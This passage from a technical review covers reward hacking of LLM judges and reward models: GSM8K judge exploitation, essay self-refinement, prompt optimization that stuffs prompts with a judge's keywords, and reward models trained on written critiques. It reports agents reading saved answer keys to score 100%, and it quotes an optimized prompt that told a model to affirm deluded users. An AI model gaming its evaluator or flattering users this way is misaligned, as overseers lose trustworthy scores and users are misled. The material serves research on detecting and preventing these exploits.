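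The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2. Lyu and colleagues held back three of the judges to test whether the method transferred. The policy exploited a pattern in five of the nine runs against these judges. Exposure correctly predicted the pattern in all five, and the false-positive rate alone did so in three. A threshold of 1.92 rewards per step, taken from the other judges, correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs.

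In four further runs, the researchers used a rule to reject one known pattern, and each time the policy exploited a different flaw in the judge. Exposure predicted the new flaw in three of the four runs.

A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. A judge fine-tuned to verify answers was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary outputs, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. But on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one.

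Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a rewarded output in a group of eight has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of outputs on hard problems and 65% on easy ones, which gives advantages of about 1.9 and 0.7. On an easy problem, an accepted trick competes with several correct answers that earn the same reward.

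Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more often later spread. The evidence comes from one small policy, runs of 300 steps and patterns researchers already knew about. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation, so the study shows which planted flaw the policy exploits, but not how often such flaws arise naturally.

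### Fluent wrong answers on school mathematics

Policies routinely write wrong answers with plausible working, and these are much harder to list in advance than answers with no content. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about GSM8K answers, in a format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter model went from accepting 72% of answers to accepting 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. When an answer key provided the reward instead, the acceptance rate did not rise significantly. Judges from two other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, so the policy had learned more than how to exploit quirks of its own model.

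*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, 2026) studied how the judge's quality affects this process. The two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 GSM8K solutions. Eight judges with fixed weights supplied the rewards, and the study tested 12 combinations of policy and judge. Each judge read a problem and a solution, without the reference answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward came from the probability the judge gave to "Yes" rather than "No".

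In the table, AUC is the probability that a judge, before training, scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Depth is the increase in the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, divided by the largest increase possible. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 47% late in training. That is an increase of 31 percentage points out of a possible 84, a depth of 0.37. Accuracy and acceptance are measured on 200 held-out problems.

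| Policy | Judge | AUC | Accuracy at step 150 | Acceptance, start to step 150 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, 33% accurate at start | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 33% | 47% to 58% | 0.37 |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 25% | 57% to 91% | 0.82 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 30% | 60% to 88% | 0.67 |
| | OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 21% | 59% to 94% | 0.85 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 11% | 60% to 91% | 0.83 |
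| | OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 2% | 62% to 100% | 0.99 |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 9% | 68% to 100% | 0.98 |
| 1.5B, 61% accurate at start | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 61% | 66% to 78% | 0.41 |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.808 | 59% | 69% to 90% | 0.65 |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.702 | 47% | Not recorded | 0.98 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.697 | 44% | 65% to 93% | 0.80 |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.677 | 43% | 78% to 99% | 0.97 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. Accuracy stayed flat under the best judge and fell sharply under the weakest ones. No combination's average accuracy rose more than four percentage points above its starting value at any point in training, which is about what chance alone could produce with 200 problems.

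Accuracy could also have stayed flat because the policies were too small or the training too short, so Wang repeated the training with an answer key as the reward. On 500 held-out problems, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, which suggests that the judges' rewards had held it back. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. The steep falls in accuracy under weak judges can be attributed to them, because the smaller policy was still 32% accurate after 150 steps with the answer key.

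The accuracy of the policies' training samples overstated their progress. After 50 steps of training with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the larger policy's accuracy had risen by 23 points when its answers were sampled randomly, but by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error, when it always chose the most probable next token. The policy had mostly learned to give its most likely answers more consistently. Training with the answer key had the same effect at that stage, so the rise in sampled accuracy was not itself a sign of exploitation.

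### What the judges accepted

In one problem, the task is to find how many pictures three people drew in total: Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. After 57 steps of training with the best judge, the larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then wrote "5 (Randy) + 8 (Peter) + 28 (Quincy) = 31 pictures". The right total is 41. The judge accepted the answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

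An AI agent classified the first mistake in 220 such accepted answers. In 127 the plan was wrong, in 54 the policy miscalculated, and in 28 it misread a quantity. In most combinations the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones, so length did not explain why they were accepted. Two of the weakest judges accepted even most of the wrong answers that were cut off at the length limit (88% and 97%).

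The answer format may have mattered more. With the smaller Llama judge, some policies stopped using the format from their fine-tuning and began to write "The answer is", a common phrase in Llama models' own answers. In one run, the judge accepted 95% of wrong answers in the new format and 81% of those in the old one. Wang noticed this only after the experiment and did not test whether the phrase itself caused the difference.

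### Judge quality and the speed of exploitation

Judges with a higher AUC tended to lose less of their resistance. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge also lost less. Size mattered less across families, since the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged in depth from 0.37 for Qwen2.5 to 0.85 for OLMo-2.

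This differs from Lyu and colleagues' finding that accuracy was a poor guide, probably because the exploits were different. Wang's policies exploited the judge with ordinary wrong answers, and AUC measures how well a judge handles those. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers shows little about how it scores answers with no content, which it rarely receives.

Wang found evidence against another theory, that the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how quickly the policy learns to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues expect exploitation to be worst when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang paired a 3-billion-parameter judge with the smaller of two policies and a 7-billion-parameter judge with the larger. The 3-billion-parameter judge had the bigger lead over its policy, but it lost half its resistance after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion-parameter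 judge. A second pair of combinations gave a similar result.

Twelve combinations of judge and policy are too few to settle the question. The measure of the gap is partly based on AUC, and the analysis could not separate the effects of the gap and AUC on either the speed or the depth of exploitation. Each combination had only two to four runs, and several shared a judge or a policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it was not a clear example of a weaker judge because it solved the problems about as well as the policy did and came from a different model family. All the experiments used one set of school mathematics problems, policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters and judges that answered without reasoning first.

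### Over-optimization curves

In Wang's experiments, accuracy hardly improved before it leveled off or fell. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose before it fell, and they found formulas for its whole course, using the distance the policy had moved from its starting point:

d = √KL(π ‖ π_0)

Here π is the current policy and π_0 the original one. When the proxy model picks the best of n outputs, the gold score is

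R = d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the later loss. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the score in the first formula rises to 1 at a distance of 2 and returns to 0 at a distance of 4. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data with up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a lower β, so they withstood more optimization. Policy size made little difference, with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reaching their best gold scores at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues explain the decline using length as an example. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

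Training against an LLM judge can produce the same kind of curve. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to separate test questions to give a gold score. On the medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score rose to 72%. On the science test, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

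The researchers point to generic criteria, such as "well-organized", which a policy might satisfy by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. Randomly leaving out some criteria at each step reduced the decline but did not stop it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares a weak judge with a stronger one. Of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited on medical questions, three reference models unanimously rejected 39% at the start of training and 65% at the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

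### The same errors in written critiques

A critic can make the same errors as a judge, because both are language models evaluating the same output. If the judge that accepted 31 pictures had written a critique, it might have praised the clear steps and confirmed the total. Missing a real flaw in a critique is equivalent to accepting a wrong answer, and reporting a flaw that doesn't exist is equivalent to rejecting a correct one.

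*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives some evidence of what these errors look like. It used a language model to classify about 53,000 wrongly credited criteria, based partly on the judges' written explanations. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer had not stated, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or general topic in place of the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. A stronger critic might therefore make fewer errors, but of the same kinds.

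A reader could catch the claim that 5, 8 and 28 make 31, but a policy that simply follows the critique would not. Asking a model to work through the problem before giving its verdict may not help either. In Zhou's experiments, a judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted only 1.2%. A critic could do the same on problems it can solve, but not on essays or research plans, which have no single answer.

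Using a judge that reasons in text can also make exploitation harder to detect. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a stronger model, which also served as the gold measure. Policies exploited score-only judges of every size, although this took longer with larger judges. When judges learned to reason by training on the stronger model's reasoning, the gold score kept rising because the policies had learned to write outputs that misled both the judge and the gold measure.

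## Exploitation when the loop revises text

A system can exploit a judge without any change to its weights. When a model revises a text to satisfy a judge, or an editor keeps whichever prompt scores best, the loop favors whatever the judge overrates.

### Essays that improved only for their judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They used 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of the model, the judge, scored the essay from 1 to 10 and wrote feedback. A second copy, the author, rewrote the essay in response. Each essay went through five rounds. Both copies had the same written criteria, covering grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style.

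Three people with a background in the humanities and a second judge, identical to the first, also scored each version on these criteria. Their scores did not influence the revisions. Nobody saw two versions of the same essay, and the second judge saw each version without the earlier drafts and feedback.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose far above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Scores from the judge that saw each version alone stayed close to the human scores. Human scores also kept rising for grammar and punctuation, but on the other criteria they leveled off after one revision or later fell.

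One sample run shows how a critique can supply the words that earn a higher score. In the essay, a student describes leading a school choral speaking team and ends with a joke about reaching the top three. The judge asked how the experience had shaped the student's leadership style and later life. The author changed a few words elsewhere and added two sentences after the joke, saying that the experience shaped the student's understanding of leadership and influenced "my leadership style". The judge raised the depth score from 7 to 9. In the next round the author returned the essay unchanged, but the judge lowered depth to 8 and detail from 9 to 7, so part of the earlier rise may have been noise.

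Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see. When both copies saw the same number of rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one copy saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that two copies of a model with the same history misread the criteria in the same way. A judge that sees only the current draft may therefore be harder to mislead. However, the separate judge in this experiment never guided the revisions, so its scores don't show how accurate it would be if the author were trying to satisfy it.

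GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human scores rose in its later rounds, which suggested that stronger models might be less prone to the problem. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, a separate project despite the shared surname) studied systems such as an agent that rewrites tweets to attract more engagement. The tweets also became more toxic, and the paper reports that neither better prompts nor larger models solved the problem. That experiment measured harm to a second goal, so it doesn't directly contradict the GPT-4 result. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways.

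### A prompt written in the judge's vocabulary

When a loop revises a prompt rather than an essay, an exploit can affect every later answer instead of spoiling one essay. The keyword-filled prompt mentioned earlier, from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, is an example from a company's automatic prompt optimization. The agents reviewed contract clauses and had to decide whether each one broke the rules, quote the offending text and explain the problem. A program compared the decision and the quotation with a human reviewer's, while an LLM judge compared the explanation with the reviewer's written reason.

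The judge relied too heavily on particular terms. In one case, the agent and the reviewer both objected to a revenue target in a services agreement. The agent explained that the contractor could not control the outcome, while the reviewer had written that such a target did not belong in this type of contract. Both reasons were valid, but the judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase.

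The optimizer then changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of the judge's preferred terms. The explanations' pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. Most of the company's test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each figure comes from a single run. But repeating an unchanged test usually changed the result by at most one case, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase.

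Some of the newly passing explanations may have been valid all along, since the judge had been rejecting good ones for their wording. But the fixed passage could help a bad explanation just as much, so a pass no longer showed that an explanation was sound.

A critique can make this kind of exploit easier to find. Suppose a judge accepts an explanation only if it contains one particular term out of 64. With pass-or-fail verdicts, trying one term at a time takes 32.5 attempts on average, while testing half the remaining terms together each time identifies the term in six. If a critique names the missing term, one failed attempt is enough. Such a critique isn't necessary, since the optimizer in the production case found the preferred terms without being pointed to them.

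### The controls and what they would catch

The company's later design, called PROCTOR, divides the work among several models. One diagnoses failures, another drafts changes to the prompt, and a third reviews the drafts. None of them can open files, run tests or apply a change. A coordinating agent does these things, and it follows fixed rules that the reviewer cannot override:

- A draft may normally change at most two instructions and add one example.
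- It may not tell the agent to read files, search or run commands.
- The changed prompt must still work with the scoring program and ask for the same output format.
- If the pass rate on the training cases falls, the coordinating agent restores the old prompt.

The reviewer also rejects drafts that copy about ten or more consecutive words from a training case. Any new example must be invented and illustrate a general principle. For test sets with at least 20 cases, the coordinating agent keeps some cases hidden from the other models.

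Some test sets also contain a case that no honest agent should pass, such as one whose answer key calls an ordinary period a serious violation, so a perfect score suggests cheating. In early runs, agents found saved answer keys in their working folders and scored 100% on 47 contract cases. Without access to files, they scored 68.1%.

Over about 50 rounds of optimization, these checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. The reviewer had approved six of them, but they then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

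None of the 13 involved copying the judge's vocabulary, and most of the rules would not catch this exploit. A prompt that adds the judge's preferred terms still works with the scoring program, and it raises the pass rate instead of lowering it. Hidden cases would not help if the same judge scored them. Catching the exploit requires a gold measure, such as the agent's precision in finding defects.

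The review process could reproduce the same problem. When the reviewer rejects a draft, the model that wrote it receives the objections and may try again, up to three times. The model still has the earlier objections when it revises, so a draft that passes on the third attempt may be better or may only be more closely tailored to the reviewer. The report acknowledges this risk, which its limit on retries reduces but does not remove.

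Improving the judge by rewriting its instructions was also difficult. Over four successive revisions of a judge's scoring criteria, its agreement with reference scores on 54 collections of code fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Asking for the reasons before the score, without changing the criteria, then raised agreement to 51.9%. The gain was only five collections, and a model had supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54. Still, it suggests that written reasons can improve a score if the judge produces them first.

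### Why staying close to the starting model is not enough

Developers often try to limit exploitation by keeping the optimized policy close to the original. Wahi examines how well this works for three kinds of optimization: changing a model's weights, selecting the best of several outputs, and revising a prompt. Let d be the KL divergence of the new policy from the original, and let M be the difference between the judge's largest and smallest errors. The gap between the average proxy reward and the average true reward can then grow by at most

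M × √(d / 2)

If M is 1 and d is 0.013, the gap can grow by at most about 0.08. A limit on distance therefore restricts new exploitation, but it leaves the judge's existing errors in place. The closer of two policies also may not be the safer one. Suppose a policy can write three outputs, all worthless, and the judge wrongly gives output B a score of 1 and the others 0.

| Policy | Output A | Output B | Output C | Distance | Judge's average score |
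|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Farther away | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Closer | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The closer policy exploits the judge more because its small change is toward the output that the judge overrates. The other policy changes about 20 times as much, but away from that output.

Wahi's second example has five possible outputs and two flawed judges. One judge overrates two poor outputs that the original policy produces only 4% of the time. The other overrates a worthless output that the policy produces half the time. Weight training can shift probability freely among the outputs, while prompting can only adjust one parameter within a fixed range. The table shows the average true reward, which starts at 0.31. In the last column, the results for weight training and selection are calculated from the paper's formulas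 at its highest settings.

| Method | Judge overrates rare outputs | Judge overrates a common output |
|---|---|---|
| Changing weights | Rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 | Falls to 0.09 |
| Selecting among outputs | Rises to 0.68, then falls to 0.10 | Falls to 0.00 |
| Revising the prompt | Ends at 0.60 | Falls to 0.04 |

The prompt's limited range kept it from concentrating on the rare bad outputs but didn't protect against an error the policy already made often. Wahi chose these numbers to illustrate the principle, so they don't show how often either situation arises with real models.

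Developers also rarely measure the distance d when they edit a prompt. They can count changed instructions, as PROCTOR does, but one short instruction can alter nearly every answer, and a long addition may have almost no effect. Limiting edits therefore does not limit d, so the bound above does not apply.

### Exploits stated in plain language

A prompt does have one clear advantage over a set of weights, because people can read it. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll tested how useful this is for finding exploits. They ran GEPA, the search over prompts described earlier, on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

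- **Hinted questions.** Half of the multiple-choice questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the reward goes to that wrong answer.
- **Targeted sycophancy.** Simulated users ask about delusional ideas, such as whether new streetlights are watching them. The model earns more by agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically and by giving sensible answers to skeptical ones.
- **Word chain.** The model links two words through common phrases, then lists reasons why each link might be invalid. A judge reads the list while scoring the links, so admitting a flaw can cost the model its reward.

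The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and three stronger models served in turn as the editor. In the main runs, the editor received outputs and scores but no written critiques, so the results concern learning through text in general. The researchers also trained the same policy with reinforcement learning on the same rewards.

The prompts often described the exploit in detail. One sycophancy prompt told the model to sort users into believers and skeptics, to open its replies to believers with words like "Absolutely", and never to debunk their ideas. With this prompt, the model agreed with the delusions of 92% of trusting users.

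An exploit can also be short. When the researchers cut one prompt for the hinted questions from 742 characters to 208, its reward fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. A model that ignored the hints could earn at most 0.5, so a two-sentence rule was enough to redirect most of the answers.

The researchers took answers that exploited the reward and had GPT-5 check whether the exploit was stated in the prompt, for GEPA, or in the model's reasoning before the answer, for policies trained with reinforcement learning. Among policies that exploited the reward often, GPT-5 found the exploit stated more consistently in prompts than in reasoning on all three tasks. On the word chain task, the figures were 93% for prompts from runs where the editor was told to look for exploits and 1% for reasoning. On the sycophancy task, GPT-5 found the exploit stated 45% of the time in the reasoning of the policies that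 exploited most.

These comparisons favor prompts in two ways. The researchers chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning, so the model had little need to write them down. Complicated exploits in programming tasks often appear in a model's reasoning. The researchers also explicitly asked the editor to write exploits into the prompt in most of the GEPA runs. Without that request, only one run on the sycophancy task and one on the word chain task produced frequent exploitation. The prompts from that word chain run stated the exploit for only 32% of the exploiting answers, still far more than the model's reasoning did.

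The choice of checker also mattered. When Claude Opus 5 repeated part of the checking, it disagreed with GPT-5 on 4% of the prompts and 18% of the reasoning samples. Using Claude's judgments would raise the sycophancy figure from 45% to about 75%. The prompts would still be ahead, but by less.

### Removing the exploit

Once a prompt states an exploit, someone can delete that text. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitization. They used Gemini 3 Pro in place of a human editor and told it which exploit to remove. On all three tasks, the proxy reward fell, exploitation became less common and the true reward rose.

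The word chain results show what happened to the legitimate part of the work. Half of the true reward in this task depends on whether the model honestly criticizes its answer, and the other half on the quality of the chain. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Prompt | True reward | Answers without honest self-criticism | Quality of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 0.39 | 47% | 0.25 |
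| Exploit removed, editor told what to look for | 0.49 | 25% | 0.23 |
| Exploit removed, editor given a general definition | 0.41 | 43% | 0.26 |

Removing the known exploit restored much of the self-criticism and barely changed the quality of the chains. Results varied considerably between runs, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

The content left after sanitization varied by task. One sycophancy prompt still contained the advice to show empathy, explain that there was no scientific evidence and recommend professional help, but the advice now applied to every user. A prompt for the hinted questions retained only an instruction about answer format, because the rest had been about following the hint.

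The general definition worked about as well as the specific one on the other two tasks. On the word chain task, the editor left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it had no information that users had asked for a critique. Anyone checking a prompt for exploits therefore also needs to know what the task requires.

Deleting the main instruction sometimes reduces exploitation without eliminating it. After sanitization, one prompt still described the model as a "logic engine" built to interact with a grading script, and the model still copied answers from the script more often. Another still told the model to use words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led it to support delusions with pseudoscience. The researchers think a careful reader would notice such leftovers because they look odd or unnecessary.

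GEPA can also miss exploits that reinforcement learning finds. On two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as the policies trained with reinforcement learning, although that training needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model. On the word chain task, showing the editor answers from a trained policy raised the final reward by 0.18. Prompts written this way can describe part of what a policy has learned, but a prompt that earns less reward than the policy may leave out some of its tricks.

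An optimized prompt also does not need to mention an exploit that the model already uses. In an earlier version of the word chain task, Qwen3-30B-A3B rarely criticized its own answers regardless of the prompt, so the optimized prompts did not need an instruction against doing so. Reading a prompt shows only what the optimizer added, so finding the model's existing habits requires testing its outputs.

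Even when an instruction is readable, it can be hard to tell whether it is legitimate. A demand for certain legal terms could reflect a real professional standard or a judge's bias. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes the same difficulty with numerical limits in contract rules. A limit is legitimate if it comes from a published standard but overfitted if it was inferred from three failed test cases, and the wording can be identical in both cases.

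## Training the reward model on written judgments instead of scores

Most of the exploits described so far worked because the evaluator kept making the same mistakes. Developers can also use critiques to correct the evaluator. The policy still receives only the evaluator's scores as feedback.

### Early reward models with critiques

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) attached a model-written critique to each answer and trained a reward model to score the two together. A reward model trained on 5,000 labeled pairs of answers with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo was more accurate on a standard benchmark than one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. Critiques from a weak model sometimes lowered accuracy, and critiques brought no overall gain when the reward model started from a model already trained on many human preferences.

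Part of the benefit came from having the critique available at the moment of scoring. When Ye and colleagues prompted a judge to write a critique before its score, without any further training, its accuracy on reasoning tasks rose from 7% to 37%. (Ties counted as errors, which may help explain the low figures.)

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, trained a reward model to write its own critique and then score the answer. They kept only training examples where the critiques' scores agreed with human preferences. The model was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and LLM judges. Critique writing improved over several passes through the data, but score prediction tended to overfit after one, so the researchers left score prediction until the last pass.

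These accuracy gains don't show whether the reward models were harder to exploit, and Ye and colleagues did not train a policy against theirs.

### Stories, research plans and a stand-in expert

Ye and Benton ran the most direct test of whether written judgments make a reward model harder to exploit. They studied how to train a policy when an expert can judge its outputs well but has time for only a few. They used a frontier model as the expert and a much weaker model as both the policy and the starting point for the proxy reward model.

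In the first task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI safety research and planned the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert followed each written assessment with a score from 0 to 100. These scores were somewhat noisy, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points when Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly.

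Training went in rounds:

1. The expert judges a sample of outputs, and the researchers use its judgments to improve the proxy.
2. The policy trains against the proxy's scores.
3. Training stops after a fixed number of steps, or when a check on about 100 outputs shows that the expert's score has fallen.
4. The expert judges the policy's latest outputs, and the researchers update the proxy before training resumes.

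The researchers report the share of the performance gap recovered. To find the top of the gap, they trained the policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 judgments and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, so recovering 80% of the gap for stories means gaining about 31 points. The policy's outputs eventually lost their variety and the researchers chose by hand where to stop, so the top of the gap is not a true maximum.

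### Scores against written judgments

The table compares the main versions of the proxy. The second column applies to stories.

| Proxy reward model | Expert judgments | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, research plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model with the expert's grading prompt | Only to decide when to stop | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric in the prompt | About 3,000 | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Two graded examples for each story topic or proposal | About 5,000 | About 35% | No improvement |
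| Trained on full written judgments, most data | 20,000, then 10,000 per round | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on full written judgments, least data | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | About 80% | 100% |
| Trained on written feedback without scores | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | About 80% | – |
| Trained on scores alone | 20,000, then 10,000 per round | Over-optimized within 200 steps in every round | – |

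Changing the grading prompt helped only with stories, and mostly in the first round. The expert model wrote each rubric, a list of criteria with scoring instructions, from ten graded outputs. Most of the 3,000 judgments were used to choose among rubrics and check for over-optimization. Later rubrics did not raise the expert's scores for the stories, and the proxy eventually gave nearly every story a top score. For research plans, rubrics did no better than the original grading prompt.

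Training the weights of the weak proxy model worked much better. In the version with full judgments, the proxy learned to reproduce the expert's assessment, its deliberation about the score, and the score itself. In the version without scores, the proxy read the expert's feedback and then graded the same story in its own words. The researchers discarded gradings that mentioned the feedback, then trained the proxy to write the remaining ones without seeing the feedback. This version did as well as the one with full judgments on the same amount of data, so the expert's scores added little to its written feedback.

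The score-only proxy started with almost seven times as many judgments as the smallest versions trained on written judgments, yet the policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps every time. Fresh scores restored the proxy's agreement with the expert at the start of each round, but the agreement soon collapsed again. With written judgments, the policy trained for 500 to 800 steps between updates.

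Collecting new judgments after the first round mattered, as did having judgments in writing. Ye and Benton retrained the policy from scratch with proxies from different rounds. Proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, did not.

### Tracking the proxy's agreement with the expert

To follow a proxy's quality, the researchers compared its advantages with those the expert's scores would have produced. If one training step changes the probability of each output in proportion to its proxy advantage, the expert's average score changes by approximately

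ΔJ ≈ η × average of (A_expert × A_proxy)

Here η is the step size, and the average is over outputs sampled from the current policy. The advantage correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, is this product divided by the standard deviations of the two sets of advantages for each prompt, then averaged over prompts. The table gives an invented example with four stories and two proxies.

| Story | Expert's advantage | Accurate proxy | Exploited proxy |
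|---|---|---|---|
| A | +15 | +2 | −1 |
| B | +5 | +1 | +1 |
| C | −5 | −1 | −2 |
| D | −15 | −2 | +2 |
| **Correlation** | | 0.99 | −0.42 |

Training on the second proxy would make story D, the worst of the four, more likely and lower the expert's average score.

A high correlation at the start usually led to better results among proxies of the same kind. But the correlation fell during training, and it fell faster for the proxies that the policy exploited sooner. It also did not reliably warn of declines. In later rounds with rubrics, the expert's score sometimes dropped while the correlation was still positive, and the formula kept predicting gains during these drops. Ye and Benton suggest that the formula misses sudden failures, such as incoherent or extremely long stories. Measuring the correlation cleanly also took about a thousand expert judgments.

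### Two changes at once

The written-judgment proxy writes an assessment before it scores a story, while the score-only proxy returns a number immediately through a new output layer. The two differ in what they were trained on and in how much computation they use per story, and either difference could explain why one was harder to exploit.

The weak model with the original grading prompt also reasoned in text before scoring, but it recovered only 8% of the gap for stories, so reasoning alone did not protect it. This is only a partial check, because that model had not learned from the expert at all. The experiment has no proxy that reasons in text and learns only from the expert's scores.

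The training settings may also have put the score-only proxy at a disadvantage. It used the same settings as the written version, including three passes through the data. Ye and colleagues and Yu and colleagues found that score-predicting models tend to overfit after more than one pass. An overfitted proxy could agree well with the expert on familiar stories but fail as soon as the policy's writing changed, which is the pattern Ye and Benton observed.

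The comparison between scores and written judgments used only stories, with one or two random seeds per method. The gap between 200 steps and several hundred is large compared with the variation between runs. But repeated failure over several rounds is weaker evidence than it seems, because each round continued from the same policy and proxy.

### Reward models that all reason in text

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of supervision. Its reward models all explain their reasoning before choosing the better of two answers. The researchers rewarded some models for every correct verdict, and others only when the explanation also matched a reference explanation from Gemini 3 Pro. They then used each reward model to train a Qwen3-8B policy on prompts from real users.

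In the table, "flawed reasons" is the share of correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 whose explanation did not match the reference. The third column averages four benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. The last column averages those four and four more that cover conversation, writing and following instructions.

| Reward model | Flawed reasons | Mathematics, science and code | All eight benchmarks |
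|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | – | 64.2 | 53.9 |
| 8B, untrained | 45.8% | 62.8 | 58.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 44.6% | 59.5 | 57.6 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 34.6% | 62.5 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 40.0% | 62.6 | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 46.9% | 61.9 | 59.4 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 29.2% | 63.4 | 61.7 |

Supervising the reasons raised the policy's overall average by about two points at both sizes. Extra computation probably does not explain the gain, since every reward model reasoned in text. However, the reference explanations brought in knowledge from a much stronger model, and the verdict-only version never received that knowledge. All the policies lost some ability in mathematics, science and code. Supervising the reasons reduced this loss compared with training on verdicts alone, but the loss was just as small with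 the untrained 8B reward model.

Lai and colleagues also found a clear case of over-optimization. RRM-32B, a specialized reward model that reasons at length, was about as accurate as the untrained Qwen3-14B on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had flawed reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Rewards rose steadily in training with either model, but the benchmark scores of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while those of the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. Written reasoning therefore doesn't prevent a policy from exploiting the reward model if the reasons are bad.

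Across all the reward models tested, the policy's final performance correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with how often the reward model was right for the right reason, but at only 0.22 to 0.38 with verdict accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, so a single collapse could change them a lot.

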